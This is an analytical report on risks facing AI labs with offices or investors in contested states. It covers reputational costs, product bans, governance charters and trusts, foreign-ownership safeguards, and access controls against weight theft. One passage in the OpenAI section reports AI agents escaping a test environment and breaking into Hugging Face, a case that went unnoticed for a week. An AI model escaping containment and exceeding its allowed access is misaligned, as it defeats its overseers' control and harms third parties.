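A lab in a contested location could lose recruits, staff, customers, investors, or access to foreign governments. The public, which has to take the lab's safety claims largely on trust, could also stop believing them. Criticism alone does very little harm, so the table lists what each audience would do if the lab's reputation had really suffered, and what people might mistake for such damage.

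| Audience | Action that would show a real cost | Weaker evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Recruits and staff | Candidates refuse offers, or employees resign, because of the location | Online complaints from people who never applied |
| Customers | Buyers cancel contracts or choose a competitor because of the link | Boycott calls from non-customers |
| Investors | Funds stay away, sell, or demand a lower price | The size of a successful funding round |
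| Foreign governments | Officials ban the product or exclude the lab from contracts | Critical speeches |
| The public | People who learn of the link believe the lab's safety claims less | Downloads and share prices |

Outsiders rarely learn when a candidate turns down a job because of its location. Safe Superintelligence's hires from Google show that some strong candidates accept Tel Aviv. Even the company may not know why others declined, since a candidate who objects to the location can cite the salary instead.

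Being based in the United States can also put customers off. During a standoff between Anthropic and the Trump administration in June 2026, the cloud analyst David Linthicum told Fortune (2026) that foreign customers might gradually turn to suppliers in their own countries. His forecast is weaker evidence than a list of lost contracts would be.

### What share prices show

Economists have measured investors' reactions more precisely than any other audience's. In *The Value of Names*, an October 2025 preprint, Kreitmeir, Lane and Raschky studied how mining companies' shares moved after the murder of an activist involved in a mining dispute. They compiled records of 354 attacks with 496 victims in 31 countries. They linked a company to an attack if news or human-rights reports named it or its mine, whether or not it had any part in the killing. Their main test uses 167 pairs of a company and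 a killing, according to a June 2026 summary by Kreitmeir and colleagues.

The researchers estimated how each share would have performed without the killing, based on how it had moved with its stock market over 250 trading days, ending 30 days before the killing. The abnormal return is the actual return minus this estimate. If a share normally matches the market, and it falls 1.5% on a day when the market rises 0.5%, its abnormal return is −2 percentage points. The researchers added up each share's abnormal returns over the ten trading days after the killing.

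The companies' shares lost 2.0 percentage points on average. They barely moved on the day itself, fell about 0.7 points the next day, and dropped most steeply between the fifth and tenth days. The median company lost $100–150 million in market value. Comparing each company with a weighted blend of similar ones raised the estimated loss to about 6.1 points, so the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size.

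Share losses depended heavily on news coverage. The researchers measured how crowded the news was by the time American broadcasters gave to the day's top three stories. For killings on crowded days, they found no loss distinguishable from zero. For killings on quiet days, the shares fell clearly, and after ten days the difference between the two groups was 4.1 points. The killings on crowded days were presumably just as serious, so investors seem to have reacted to publicity at least as much as to the abuse.

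Hedge funds cut their holdings in these companies by about 7.8% in the following quarter, while pension funds hardly changed theirs. Customers from countries with strong civil liberties signed fewer new contracts. The estimated fall was 32% in the preprint and 19–21% in the later summary. Customers from authoritarian countries did not sign fewer contracts. The paper was still under review in June 2026.

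Lesser controversies appear to cause smaller losses. *ESG Reputation Risk Matters* (2023) examined companies criticised on social media over environmental, social or governance matters, and found an average loss of 0.29% on the day. Government penalties make it hard to separate the effect of disapproval from that of lost business. In *Targeting the Corps*, Maystadt, Tsang and colleagues studied firms connected to the Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps, a Chinese state organisation under American sanctions. These firms' share returns were 1–2% lower than those of other companies when the sanctions began, but investors may simply have expected them to sell less.

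Research on companies that left Russia after its 2022 invasion of Ukraine comes closer to a lab's choice of whether to stay in a country, but the results conflict. *Corporate decisions in times of war*, by Tosun and Eshraghi, found that companies that stayed did worse in the first two weeks than those that left. Board Agenda reports a study with the opposite result, in which shares fell at firms that left and returns didn't change at firms that took no action. Tosun, Eshraghi and Vigne offer a partial explanation for such disagreements, which is that the effect of leaving depends on the period measured. Investors at first preferred compromises to either extreme, but over a longer period the companies that made a clean break lost less.

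### How far this applies to AI labs

These methods need a daily share price. *It Pays For Companies To Leave Russia* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2022) excluded private companies for this reason. Safe Superintelligence has only the valuations that its investors agree to in each funding round. A 2% loss on its April 2025 valuation of $32 billion would be $640 million. Nobody could observe such a loss, because an investor who disliked the Tel Aviv office would stay out of the next round.

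Investors also learn of a killing when it is reported, whereas serious investors will have known about a lab's office or shareholder before they bought, so the price may not move when a newspaper mentions it. And a buyer of copper can usually find another mine, while a customer who thinks one lab has the best model may tolerate a lot before switching. The mining study supports only the fairly narrow prediction that a lab would probably lose some investors and some customers in democracies if reporters tied it to a particular grave abuse in a week with little other news. It offers little evidence about an office where no such abuse has happened.

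Anthropic's shares have traded publicly since November 2026, so economists can now study the company too. To follow Kreitmeir and colleagues exactly, they would need about 280 trading days of prices before an event, so the first usable scandal would have to break in late 2027 or later.

Even a real loss to shareholders may not change anyone's behavior. Wesley Longhofer, a sociologist not involved in the mining study, told Quartz that civil society has its greatest leverage when it restricts a company's access to markets. But Kreitmeir and colleagues found more killings linked to companies that paid a larger share of a country's mining royalties, which suggests that local interests sustained the violence regardless of share prices. A state that pressured an AI lab would be in a similar position, because the lab's shareholders would bear most of the loss.

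### The bans on Kaspersky and DeepSeek

A foreign government can do a company far more damage than a 2% fall in share prices by banning its products. The Russian company Kaspersky lost the whole American market for its antivirus software. Antivirus software is well placed for spying because it reads the files on a computer and can send suspicious ones to its maker. In September 2017, a few days after the large electronics retailer Best Buy stopped selling Kaspersky's software, the US Department of Homeland Security gave federal agencies 90 days to start removing it. Congress wrote the federal ban into law that December, and in June 2024 the Commerce Department banned sales to all American customers. Kaspersky then closed its American business.

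Kaspersky has acknowledged that in 2014 its software copied secret American hacking tools from a home computer. The company says this happened during an ordinary search for malware and that it deleted the files. In 2017 American newspapers, citing unnamed sources, reported that Russian government hackers had used Kaspersky's software to find secret files. The company denies helping any government to spy, and the United States has never published proof that Kaspersky knowingly did so.

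The US Commerce Department did not think it needed such proof. It based its decision on Russia's power to direct Kaspersky and on what the software could do if Russia used that power. Although Kaspersky had already moved the processing of many customers' data to Switzerland and opened centres where outsiders could inspect its source code, the department decided that only a complete ban would remove the risk. This suggests that a lab's own safeguards may not reassure foreign governments.

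Regulators had more evidence of misconduct against DeepSeek. In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority restricted DeepSeek's chatbot after the company claimed European law did not apply to it. South Korea's regulator suspended new downloads in February and later found that the app had sent users' information to companies in China and the United States without their consent. Downloads resumed in April after DeepSeek made changes. Security researchers also found that anyone on the internet could open a DeepSeek database containing chat histories.

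Each of these findings concerned privacy or carelessness, and none showed that Chinese intelligence officers had read anyone's chats. Taiwan and Australia barred DeepSeek from government devices because of what might happen to the data. The bans are a reasonable precaution, since a ministry can easily use another chatbot, but they aren't evidence that the company has spied for anyone.

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told American senators in May 2025 that the company did not let its employees use DeepSeek's app, partly because the app stored data in China. But Microsoft offered customers DeepSeek's R1 model on its own servers. At least for Microsoft, the location of the computers mattered more than the nationality of the developer. This is somewhat reassuring for a lab that keeps its customers' data out of the contested state.

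No government appears to have banned an AI lab over an office in Israel or a shareholder in the Gulf. Government bans on AI labs seem to depend more on rivalries between states than on human-rights records. The United States has relaxed its chip export rules for the United Arab Emirates despite the country's low Freedom House score.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

In 2025 Microsoft cut off some services to Unit 8200, the Israeli military's electronic eavesdropping unit. Employees had been campaigning since 2024 against the company's sales to the Israeli military. In April 2025 two of them interrupted Microsoft's fiftieth-anniversary event, and both lost their jobs. In May the company said it had found no evidence that the military had used Microsoft's technology to harm people in Gaza, but admitted it could not see what customers did on their own servers.

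On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call, citing leaked company documents and interviews with insiders, reported that Israel's Unit 8200 was storing huge numbers of intercepted Palestinian phone calls in Microsoft's cloud, many of them on servers in the Netherlands. Microsoft hired outside lawyers to investigate. Later that month protesters occupied the office of Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and the company fired several employees. On 25 September Smith said the review had found evidence supporting parts of the report, and that Microsoft had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. He said Microsoft did not provide technology for the mass surveillance of civilians.

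The decision left in place Microsoft's other contracts with the Israeli military and its cybersecurity work for the country. According to the Guardian, the unit had moved its data out of the Netherlands within days of the August article and planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. The surveillance may well have continued after Microsoft stopped providing those services.

After more than a year of protest had failed to end the arrangement, evidence that a customer was breaking Microsoft's rules led the company to end part of it in seven weeks. The protests may still have helped by keeping reporters interested and encouraging insiders to talk. In April 2024, Google employees held sit-ins over an Israeli government cloud contract. Google fired about 50 people, by the protesters' count, and kept the contract. Staff seem to have more power when they can document a specific breach than when they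 object to a customer generally.

Safe Superintelligence's staff would find it harder to apply this kind of pressure. The company has no customers whose conduct they could expose, and its Israeli researchers all accepted the location when they joined.

### The charge of a double standard

Anthropic has faced a different criticism, that it condemns authoritarian governments while taking their money. In May 2026 it published a policy paper arguing that democracies must lead in AI. Biddle (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI*, an article for the news site The Intercept, that the policy paper did not mention Abu Dhabi's stake in the company. He called this a "double standard" and said Anthropic was just as "ethically flexible" as its competitors. He also objected that American leadership did not guarantee safety, because the United States already uses AI for military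 and intelligence work and to repress minorities.

Anthropic declined to comment for the article. A year earlier, according to Liberal.gr's *Anthropic*, the company's spokesman Christopher Nulty had said that the supply chain for developing AI models should be on American soil, and that Anthropic was willing to serve the Middle East commercially under its usage policy. Dario Amodei made the same distinction in his 2025 memo to staff, in which he also complained that the media were "always looking for hypocrisy". The memo appears in Tangermann's *Leaked Slack Messages Show CEO of “Ethical AI” Startup Anthropic*, which makes that accusation.

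Anthropic's distinction is valid, because a government that owns a data centre full of advanced chips can train models or run surveillance on them, and a minority shareholder can't. But Anthropic's answer doesn't address the money itself. MGX, the Emirati state fund, had a paper gain of roughly $20 billion by the close of Anthropic's first day of trading, its spokesperson told The National's *Abu Dhabi's MGX emerges as major winner in Anthropic IPO* (2026), so its whole stake must have been worth more. Biddle has good reason to say that a paper about the danger of authoritarian governments should have told readers that one of them owned part of Anthropic. His broader claim, that Anthropic is no more principled than its competitors, is harder to accept so soon after the company gave up Pentagon work over two restrictions.

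The article had no obvious effect on Anthropic's finances. Five months later the company held a record public share sale, and MGX bought more shares in it.

### Why fundraising does not measure trust

Safe Superintelligence raised billions of dollars while it had an office in Tel Aviv, and Anthropic raised billions with Gulf funds among its owners. Neither company could have raised so much if such links deterred most investors. This is good evidence against a large investor penalty, but it can't rule out a small one, because nobody knows what their shares would have sold for without those links.

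Many investors can also disapprove of a lab's location without changing how much it raises. Suppose 100 funds consider a $10 billion round and 60 refuse because of the location. If the other 40 have $15 billion to spend, the lab still raises the full amount, and the public sees only a successful round.

Those who do invest may care little about safety or doubt the lab's claims. Anthropic devoted 93 of the 335 pages in its prospectus to risks, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. David Hsu of the Wharton School told CBS News that the company was asking investors to fund more autonomous AI while acknowledging that "capability could outpace safety". An investor could believe all of this and still buy shares, since shareholders would collect the profits while much of the harm would fall on other people.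 Chakravorti (2026) complains in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that Anthropic wrote little in its filing about the risks to everyone else, and wants AI companies to publish a second prospectus for the public.

The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought that Anthropic had played down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety so that it would sound like a normal company. If he is right, Anthropic's managers doubted that a strong commitment to safety would help sell shares.

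MGX's purchases show that investing in a lab is weak evidence of trusting it. According to The National's *Abu Dhabi's MGX touts participation in Anthropic's $65bn Series H funding* (2026), the fund praised Anthropic's "continued investment in safety and interpretability research" when it joined the company's spring round. But it also co-led a $122 billion round for OpenAI and joined a $20 billion round for xAI, Gulf News' *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* reports. A fund that backs three competitors with different safety policies is probably betting that AI will be profitable regardless of which lab is most careful.

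Researchers could measure trust more directly by showing a lab's safety claim to two randomly chosen groups, telling only one of them about the office in Tel Aviv or the Emirati shareholder, and asking both whether they believe the claim. With 1,000 people in each group, the margin of error on the difference would be about 4 percentage points, so the experiment would detect a large loss of trust but could miss a small one. Regulators and outside safety researchers are too few to survey this way, although their opinion probably matters more to a lab. It would be better to check whether they accept the lab's own test results or insist on testing its models themselves, and whether they are equally strict with its competitors.

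## What charters, boards and internal barriers can stop

A lab that wants outsiders to believe its safety claims can write its promises into its charter, the founding document that sets a company's purpose and the powers of its directors and shareholders. Directors who ignore the charter may be sued or lose their seats. But a charter binds only directors and shareholders, so it can't exempt the company from a lawful state order. In Delaware, where many large American companies incorporate, a company may exist only for lawful purposes, so its charter can't tell directors to defy a valid court order.

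A charter matters more when a government makes a request than when it gives an order. If a minister threatens to cancel a contract, the lab can still refuse, and its charter determines who decides and what they may consider. The charter also limits what a hostile shareholder can do. It may not help if an intelligence service secretly pressures one employee, because the directors may never find out.

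### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of US company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. Its purpose is to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity" (quoted in Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023).

In La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis argues that Elon Musk offered so much money for Twitter that its directors would have breached their duties by refusing, even if they distrusted him. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered more than the price. If a lab were a public benefit corporation, its directors could do the same when a sovereign investor tried to buy it.

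Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce this duty, and in a listed company they need 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. The Emirati fund MGX could therefore sue Anthropic for neglecting humanity's interests, but a dissident harmed by someone using Claude could not.

Anthropic added a second safeguard, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with expertise in fields such as AI safety and national security, and says the trust's arrangements insulate them from any financial interest in the company. The trust holds one Class T share, which pays nothing but lets the trustees elect directors.

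According to La Nación, Anthropic's trust elects three of the seven directors without anyone else's agreement, fewer than the majority of four that The Tech Portal reports. The other shareholders elect three more, and the founders have 50.1% of those votes. The trust nominates the seventh, but the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control, must consent to the appointment or removal. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic used an exemption from Nasdaq's rules to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee.

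This structure protects very well against a hostile shareholder, because the founders can outvote all the ordinary shareholders combined. The business partners' non-voting shares generally become ordinary voting shares when sold to an unrelated buyer, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. However, a fund that acquired votes this way would still be in the minority.

Anthropic has also planned for the founders' departure. Once most of them have left and their special share is gone, the board will divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms. A hostile buyer would then normally need to win at least two annual elections to replace most of the directors, even if it could vote on every seat. According to The Standard, the directors would still have to follow the charter's public-benefit provisions if the Class T share passed to someone who did not support Anthropic's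 mission.

An early critique on LessWrong, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, pointed out that a large enough majority of shareholders could rewrite the trust's rules. It also complained that Anthropic had not replaced two trustees with AI safety expertise who had left. The founders' voting majority makes a revolt by outside shareholders much less likely, but it leaves the trust more dependent on the founders. The seven founders decide by majority how to cast their whole vote, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, so the US government would have all of it on its side if it won over four of them.

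The trust can do little about a government order. It can't dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit explains. Gadinis says trustees who disagree with the directors would have to remove them and "may not be able to remove a majority". Any new directors would have to obey the same order.

The company's status is more useful for resisting pressure. Anthropic warns investors that it may delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its purpose, so they would have weak grounds for complaint if it turned down a government contract. When the shares began trading in November 2026, Dario Amodei promised that the company would "not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The charter allows him to keep that promise until a court upholds an order against the company.

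The board's safety and risk committee consists of the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official. They could ask for a list of everyone who had opened the model weights, but the list would not show whether any of those people had acted under threat.

### OpenAI's foundation

The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit, controls the public benefit corporation that develops and sells OpenAI's models. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the foundation appoints all the company's directors and can replace them at any time. Anthropic's trust has less power over Anthropic's board. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), OpenAI's company also needs the foundation's written approval to sell material assets, change its mission or, with some exceptions, issue new shares that carry votes on directors. A sovereign investor could hardly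 gain control without the foundation's consent.

OpenAI's directors also have a stricter duty on safety. Anthropic's directors balance safety against profit, whereas OpenAI's must consider only the mission when they decide safety and security issues, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). If MGX, which also owns shares in OpenAI, complained that a safeguard was too expensive, the directors would have to disregard its losses. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.

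California's attorney general monitors the arrangement. The foundation must give him 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control or to moving its own or the company's headquarters out of the state. He can hire experts to review the plan at the foundation's expense. Senior managers must be available to meet his office every quarter.

This supervision is useful against a hostile buyer, but it would slow a lab that wanted to escape its home government. The Pentagon gave Anthropic three days to accept its terms. OpenAI's notice period for moving its headquarters is longer than that, although the agreement makes its promise to stay in California subject to the foundation's ability to advance its mission.

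Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's safety committee, testified in court that the committee had formally requested delays to two models and that its questions had delayed others. Not For Private Gain, a group that criticised OpenAI's restructuring, quotes this testimony in its *Update* (2026) but doubts that the OpenAI Foundation is independent enough. It found no public evidence that the foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. Apart from Kolter, the same people sat on the boards of the foundation and the company, so the foundation's directors were mostly supervising themselves.

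The OpenAI Foundation has since appointed Paul Christiano, who led alignment work at OpenAI until 2021, to its board and the safety committee. He will be only a non-voting observer on the company's board, so he appears to meet a requirement that a second director serve only the foundation. Christiano also advises the US government's CAISI, where he will recuse himself from OpenAI matters and all model evaluations.

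How well the structure would resist government pressure depends partly on what OpenAI counts as a safety or security issue. The company has not published its definition, and Not For Private Gain notes that outsiders also don't know whether the committee reviewed the company's Pentagon contract. If military work falls outside the definition, directors may consider the income from it after all.

The attack on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, suggests that OpenAI's committee would be poorly placed to notice a compromised employee. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the platform. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, yet OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible, according to Not For Private Gain. An engineer copying one model for an intelligence service would leave far less evidence. The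 committee consists of part-time directors, who would depend on the company's security staff to find that evidence.

Safe Superintelligence appears to have disclosed no comparable structure. Its founders have not explained who elects the directors, what rights Nvidia received for its investment, or who could stop a release. Outsiders can't tell how well it would resist a hostile shareholder, and they have no reason to think it would resist a government order or a secret approach to an employee any better than an ordinary company would.

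### Safeguards for foreign-owned defence contractors

The US government has long experience of keeping foreign shareholders away from classified information. Before a company gets a clearance for classified work, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) checks its owners. The legal test, in eCFR's *§ 2004.34 Foreign ownership, control, or influence (FOCI)*, is whether a foreign interest can direct the company's affairs in a way that could expose classified information or harm its work on a classified contract. A foreign interest can have this power indirectly, without owning most of the shares.

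If the company fails the test, the agency can require one of several arrangements before granting a clearance. The table shows what each would mean for an AI lab.

| Arrangement | Foreign owner's position | What the lab would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | Minority stake, no right to a board seat | Formally exclude the owner from classified information |
| Security control agreement | Minority stake with a right to a board seat | Add an independent, security-cleared American director and a permanent security committee |
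| Special security agreement | Majority stake or effective control | Have more independent American directors than directors representing the owner |
| Proxy agreement | Majority stake or effective control | Let approved Americans exercise the owner's votes, and be able to run and finance itself without the owner |
| Voting trust | Majority stake or effective control | Accept the same limits, with legal title to the owner's shares passing to approved trustees |

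A special security agreement still gives the owner a direct voice in the business, according to *Field Operations*, an archived official page. Under a proxy agreement, the owner gives up that voice, according to DCSA's *Mitigation Agreements*. A board resolution would probably change little for MGX if it has no right to a seat on Anthropic's board. If MGX bought a whole lab under a proxy agreement, it would own the profits but could not choose the strategy.

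DCSA's *FOCI Roles and Responsibilities* makes the independent directors responsible for enforcing the agreement and ensuring that employees comply. ISI Defense's *How FOCI Boards Work* says that they must be "completely disinterested" American citizens who have had no previous involvement with the company or its owner. They can also be difficult to remove. The lawyers Brower and Capito (2025) warn in *Navigating Foreign Ownership Mitigation in the Commercial Space Era* that a director facing removal may complain to the government that the foreign owner is exerting improper control.

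The agreements that US companies with security clearances sign to limit foreign influence are binding, and the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) reviews compliance every year. A company that breaks one can lose its clearance and its classified work. The agreements therefore have far more force than a promise in a press release, but only for a lab that wants classified work.

Voting trusts, proxy agreements and special security agreements protect a narrow set of secrets. When the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) examined them in the 1990s, 54 companies were operating under one. According to GAO's *Defense Industrial Security*, a majority foreign-owned contractor had to accept such an agreement before it could get a clearance. But GAO found that most of the agreements were not meant to protect unclassified information under export control. *Field Operations* describes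 agreements whose security committees also oversee export-controlled matters. The weights of a commercial model may be neither classified nor subject to a specific export control, so a lab would need to extend the protection to them in its own contracts with investors.

Even then, the arrangement would protect the lab only from its foreign owners. An independent director in Virginia can't stop police from entering an office in Tel Aviv or a data centre in Abu Dhabi. The system also gives the US government a say in who sits on the lab's board, so it is a poor safeguard for a lab that is mainly worried about that government.

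### Human-rights duties and government demands

The main international standard for companies is the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. Under these principles, every company should respect human rights, even where the host state does not. This includes carrying out human-rights due diligence, a process for finding, preventing and accounting for the company's part in any such harm.

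What a company should do depends on how closely it is connected to the harm. A lab that sells a model to a police force, knowing the police will use it to find dissidents, contributes to the abuse and should stop. If the company that runs a lab's data centre abuses workers without the lab's involvement, the lab's services are only linked to the harm. The lab should use what influence it has over the operator, and consider leaving if that fails.

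Under the principles, a company facing a national law that conflicts with human rights should obey the law but look for ways to honour the rights as far as possible. Wherever it operates, it should treat the risk of contributing to gross abuses as a matter of legal compliance. A lab that received an order carrying that risk might have no acceptable option except to leave the country.

In a 2022 guide, the UN Development Programme and the UN's working group on business and human rights recommend heightened due diligence for companies in conflict areas. This means studying the conflict as well as their own conduct, including who is fighting and how the company's presence might affect them. A lab with an office in Israel would need to ask whether the army could call up its researchers, what they could bring with them, and who might be harmed as a result. It should also plan in advance how it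 would leave responsibly.

The Global Network Initiative has more specific rules on government demands. Technology companies, human-rights groups, investors and academics founded it in 2008, after the scandal over Yahoo's part in jailing Shi Tao. Its members promise to ask governments to state the legal basis for a demand in writing, to interpret demands narrowly, and to consider going to court when one appears unlawful. The rules concern freedom of expression and privacy, so they would help a lab that received a demand for users' chats, but they don't directly cover military work or the theft of model weights.

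None of these standards is legally binding in itself. No inspector enforces the Guiding Principles or the guidance on conflict areas, so outsiders mostly rely on companies' own reports. Campaigners can complain to a national contact point, as they did about Telenor, but the contact point applies separate guidelines and can't award damages.

The Global Network Initiative checks its members more closely. An independent assessor reviews each company every two or three years, and the initiative's board decides whether the company has made good-faith efforts to comply. A company that fails can lose its membership. Secrecy limits what the assessors can learn. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group, resigned from the initiative in 2013 because secret US surveillance orders prevented member companies from telling it what they were doing.

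Some governments have made parts of due diligence compulsory. Since 2017, France has required its largest companies to publish and carry out plans to prevent abuses, and people can ask a court to enforce the duty. The European Union passed a broader law in 2024, then narrowed and delayed it. Both laws target very large companies, so they would not cover a research lab with a few dozen employees. Criminal law has no such size limit, and a small lab that knowingly helped a government commit serious crimes could be prosecuted.

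### Barriers inside the lab

A lab can resist a demand for its weights more reliably if the people who receive the demand cannot comply. It can keep the weights, the encryption keys and the people who control them outside the host state. It can also make the local office a separate company that owns no part of the model. That makes an order against the office less useful, though a court may still require a local company to obtain files from its parent.

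Role-based access limits what each employee can open. An engineer who works on the training data doesn't need the model's weights, and a researcher who studies the model's behaviour may need to send it questions but not copy it. These limits also protect employees against false accusations, because the lab's records show who could have taken a file. The drawback is that people often have useful ideas about parts of a project they aren't assigned to.

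Two-person approval prevents one employee from releasing the weights alone. In May 2025 Anthropic said it had introduced such a rule for access to weights and was limiting how fast data could leave the systems that stored them. With a limit of 10 gigabytes per day, a thief would need 50 days to copy 500 gigabytes of weights over the network. Two-person approval fails if the second person approves requests without reading them, so at least one approver should work outside the host state and check why the file is needed.

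Disclosure makes secret demands harder to use repeatedly. Twice a year, a lab can publish the number of demands it has received from each government, even if it is zero. Managers outside the host state should prepare the report, since a secrecy order may forbid local staff from contributing. Some companies regularly publish a statement that they have received no secret orders, and drop it when they receive one. The legality of this practice is uncertain, because a judge may treat dropping the statement as disclosing the order.

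A lab should also decide in advance what would make it leave. It might commit to closing the office if the state detained an employee to obtain research, passed a law requiring access to weights, or ordered the lab to do military work. Managers would find it easier to follow a written rule than to decide while they still hoped that talks with the government would improve. The plan should set aside money to relocate staff and require the lab to delete sensitive files before anyone else takes over the office. Otherwise the files could pass to the new occupant, as Telenor's customer records passed to its buyer.

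### A hypothetical lab of 60 people

Suppose a lab has 60 employees, 20 of them in a host state that might want its work. It has one main model and no customers. It could organise the 20 people's access in one of these ways:

- **Full shared access:** everyone can read the code and copy the weights.
- **Partitioned access:** the 20 can work on the main model through computers abroad, but see only the files they need. Copying the weights requires approval from someone outside the host state.
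- **No weights access:** the 20 have no account on the machines that hold the main model. They work on small models, public models and theory.

Secret pressure is much more likely to succeed under the first arrangement than under the second. If the state has a 10% chance of persuading or forcing each of the 20 to help, and each can copy the weights alone, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. If copying also needs approval from one of five people abroad, and the state has a 1% chance with each of them, its chance of getting at least one to approve is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5%. The state then needs both an insider and an approver, so its overall chance falls to 0.88 × 0.05, or about 4%.

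These percentages are invented, and the calculation assumes that success with one person doesn't affect the chance of success with another. A capable intelligence service might approach several people at once, trick an approver instead of threatening one, or hack the servers without involving any employee. Still, the example shows why a lab should pay more attention to how many people can copy the weights on their own than to whether it trusts each of them.

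The next table assumes that the state makes its demand of the local office and that managers abroad want to resist.

| Demand | Full shared access | Partitioned access | No weights access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand over the weights | Stops nothing, since any of the 20 can comply | Stops most attempts, but staff can still describe the methods | Stops the office from complying, and staff know less about the methods |
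| Do military work | Stops nothing, since the state can use both the staff and the model | Managers abroad can cut off the model, but not the staff's skills | The state can use only the staff's skills and lesser models |
| Stay silent | Stops nothing | Records abroad may reveal unusual requests | Stops nothing, but staff have fewer secrets to pass on |
| Dismiss a researcher | Stops nothing | Stops nothing | Stops nothing |
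| Cost in research | None | Restricts exchange between 800 of 1,770 pairs of colleagues | Removes 20 of 60 people from the main project |

Sixty people form 1,770 possible pairs (60 × 59 / 2). Of these, 800 (40 × 20), or about 45%, link someone in the host state with someone elsewhere. Under partitioned access, they could still talk, but each would have to check what the other was allowed to know. Most pairs in a real lab rarely work together, so the burden would probably be lighter than 45% suggests. It would be heaviest at a lab that runs a single shared project with no real separation between its offices, as Safe Superintelligence reportedly does.

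Removing the 20 from the main project has greater drawbacks than partitioning access. It could defeat the purpose of hiring them by keeping rare talent away from the work that needs it. Removal might still be worthwhile if the model were dangerous enough and the host's courts weak enough. For most labs, partitioned access seems better because it prevents most of the loss of weights and lets everyone contribute.

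Access rules help much less with the other demands. If the army ordered the 20 employees to work on a targeting system, managers could cut off their access to the model and refuse to supply anything else, but they could not excuse an employee from a lawful call-up. A charter like Anthropic's would let the directors accept the financial cost of refusing. With exit conditions, they would know when to close the office. If half the 20 agreed to move, the lab would lose the other ten, a sixth of its staff, and they could still face questions about its research.

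The hardest demands for a lab to resist are those an employee is told to keep secret, because managers may not know about them. Records on the servers abroad might show that she asked for files outside her role, but not that an officer asked her to explain what she already knew. Regular private conversations outside the host state would give her a safer chance to report such a demand, though she might still say nothing if her family lived in that state.

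Suppose the state wanted the lab to dismiss a researcher who had criticised the war. If managers abroad made all staffing decisions, the local director could truthfully say that she had no power to comply. The state could then threaten to close the office, and the managers would have to choose between dismissing the researcher and risking 20 jobs.
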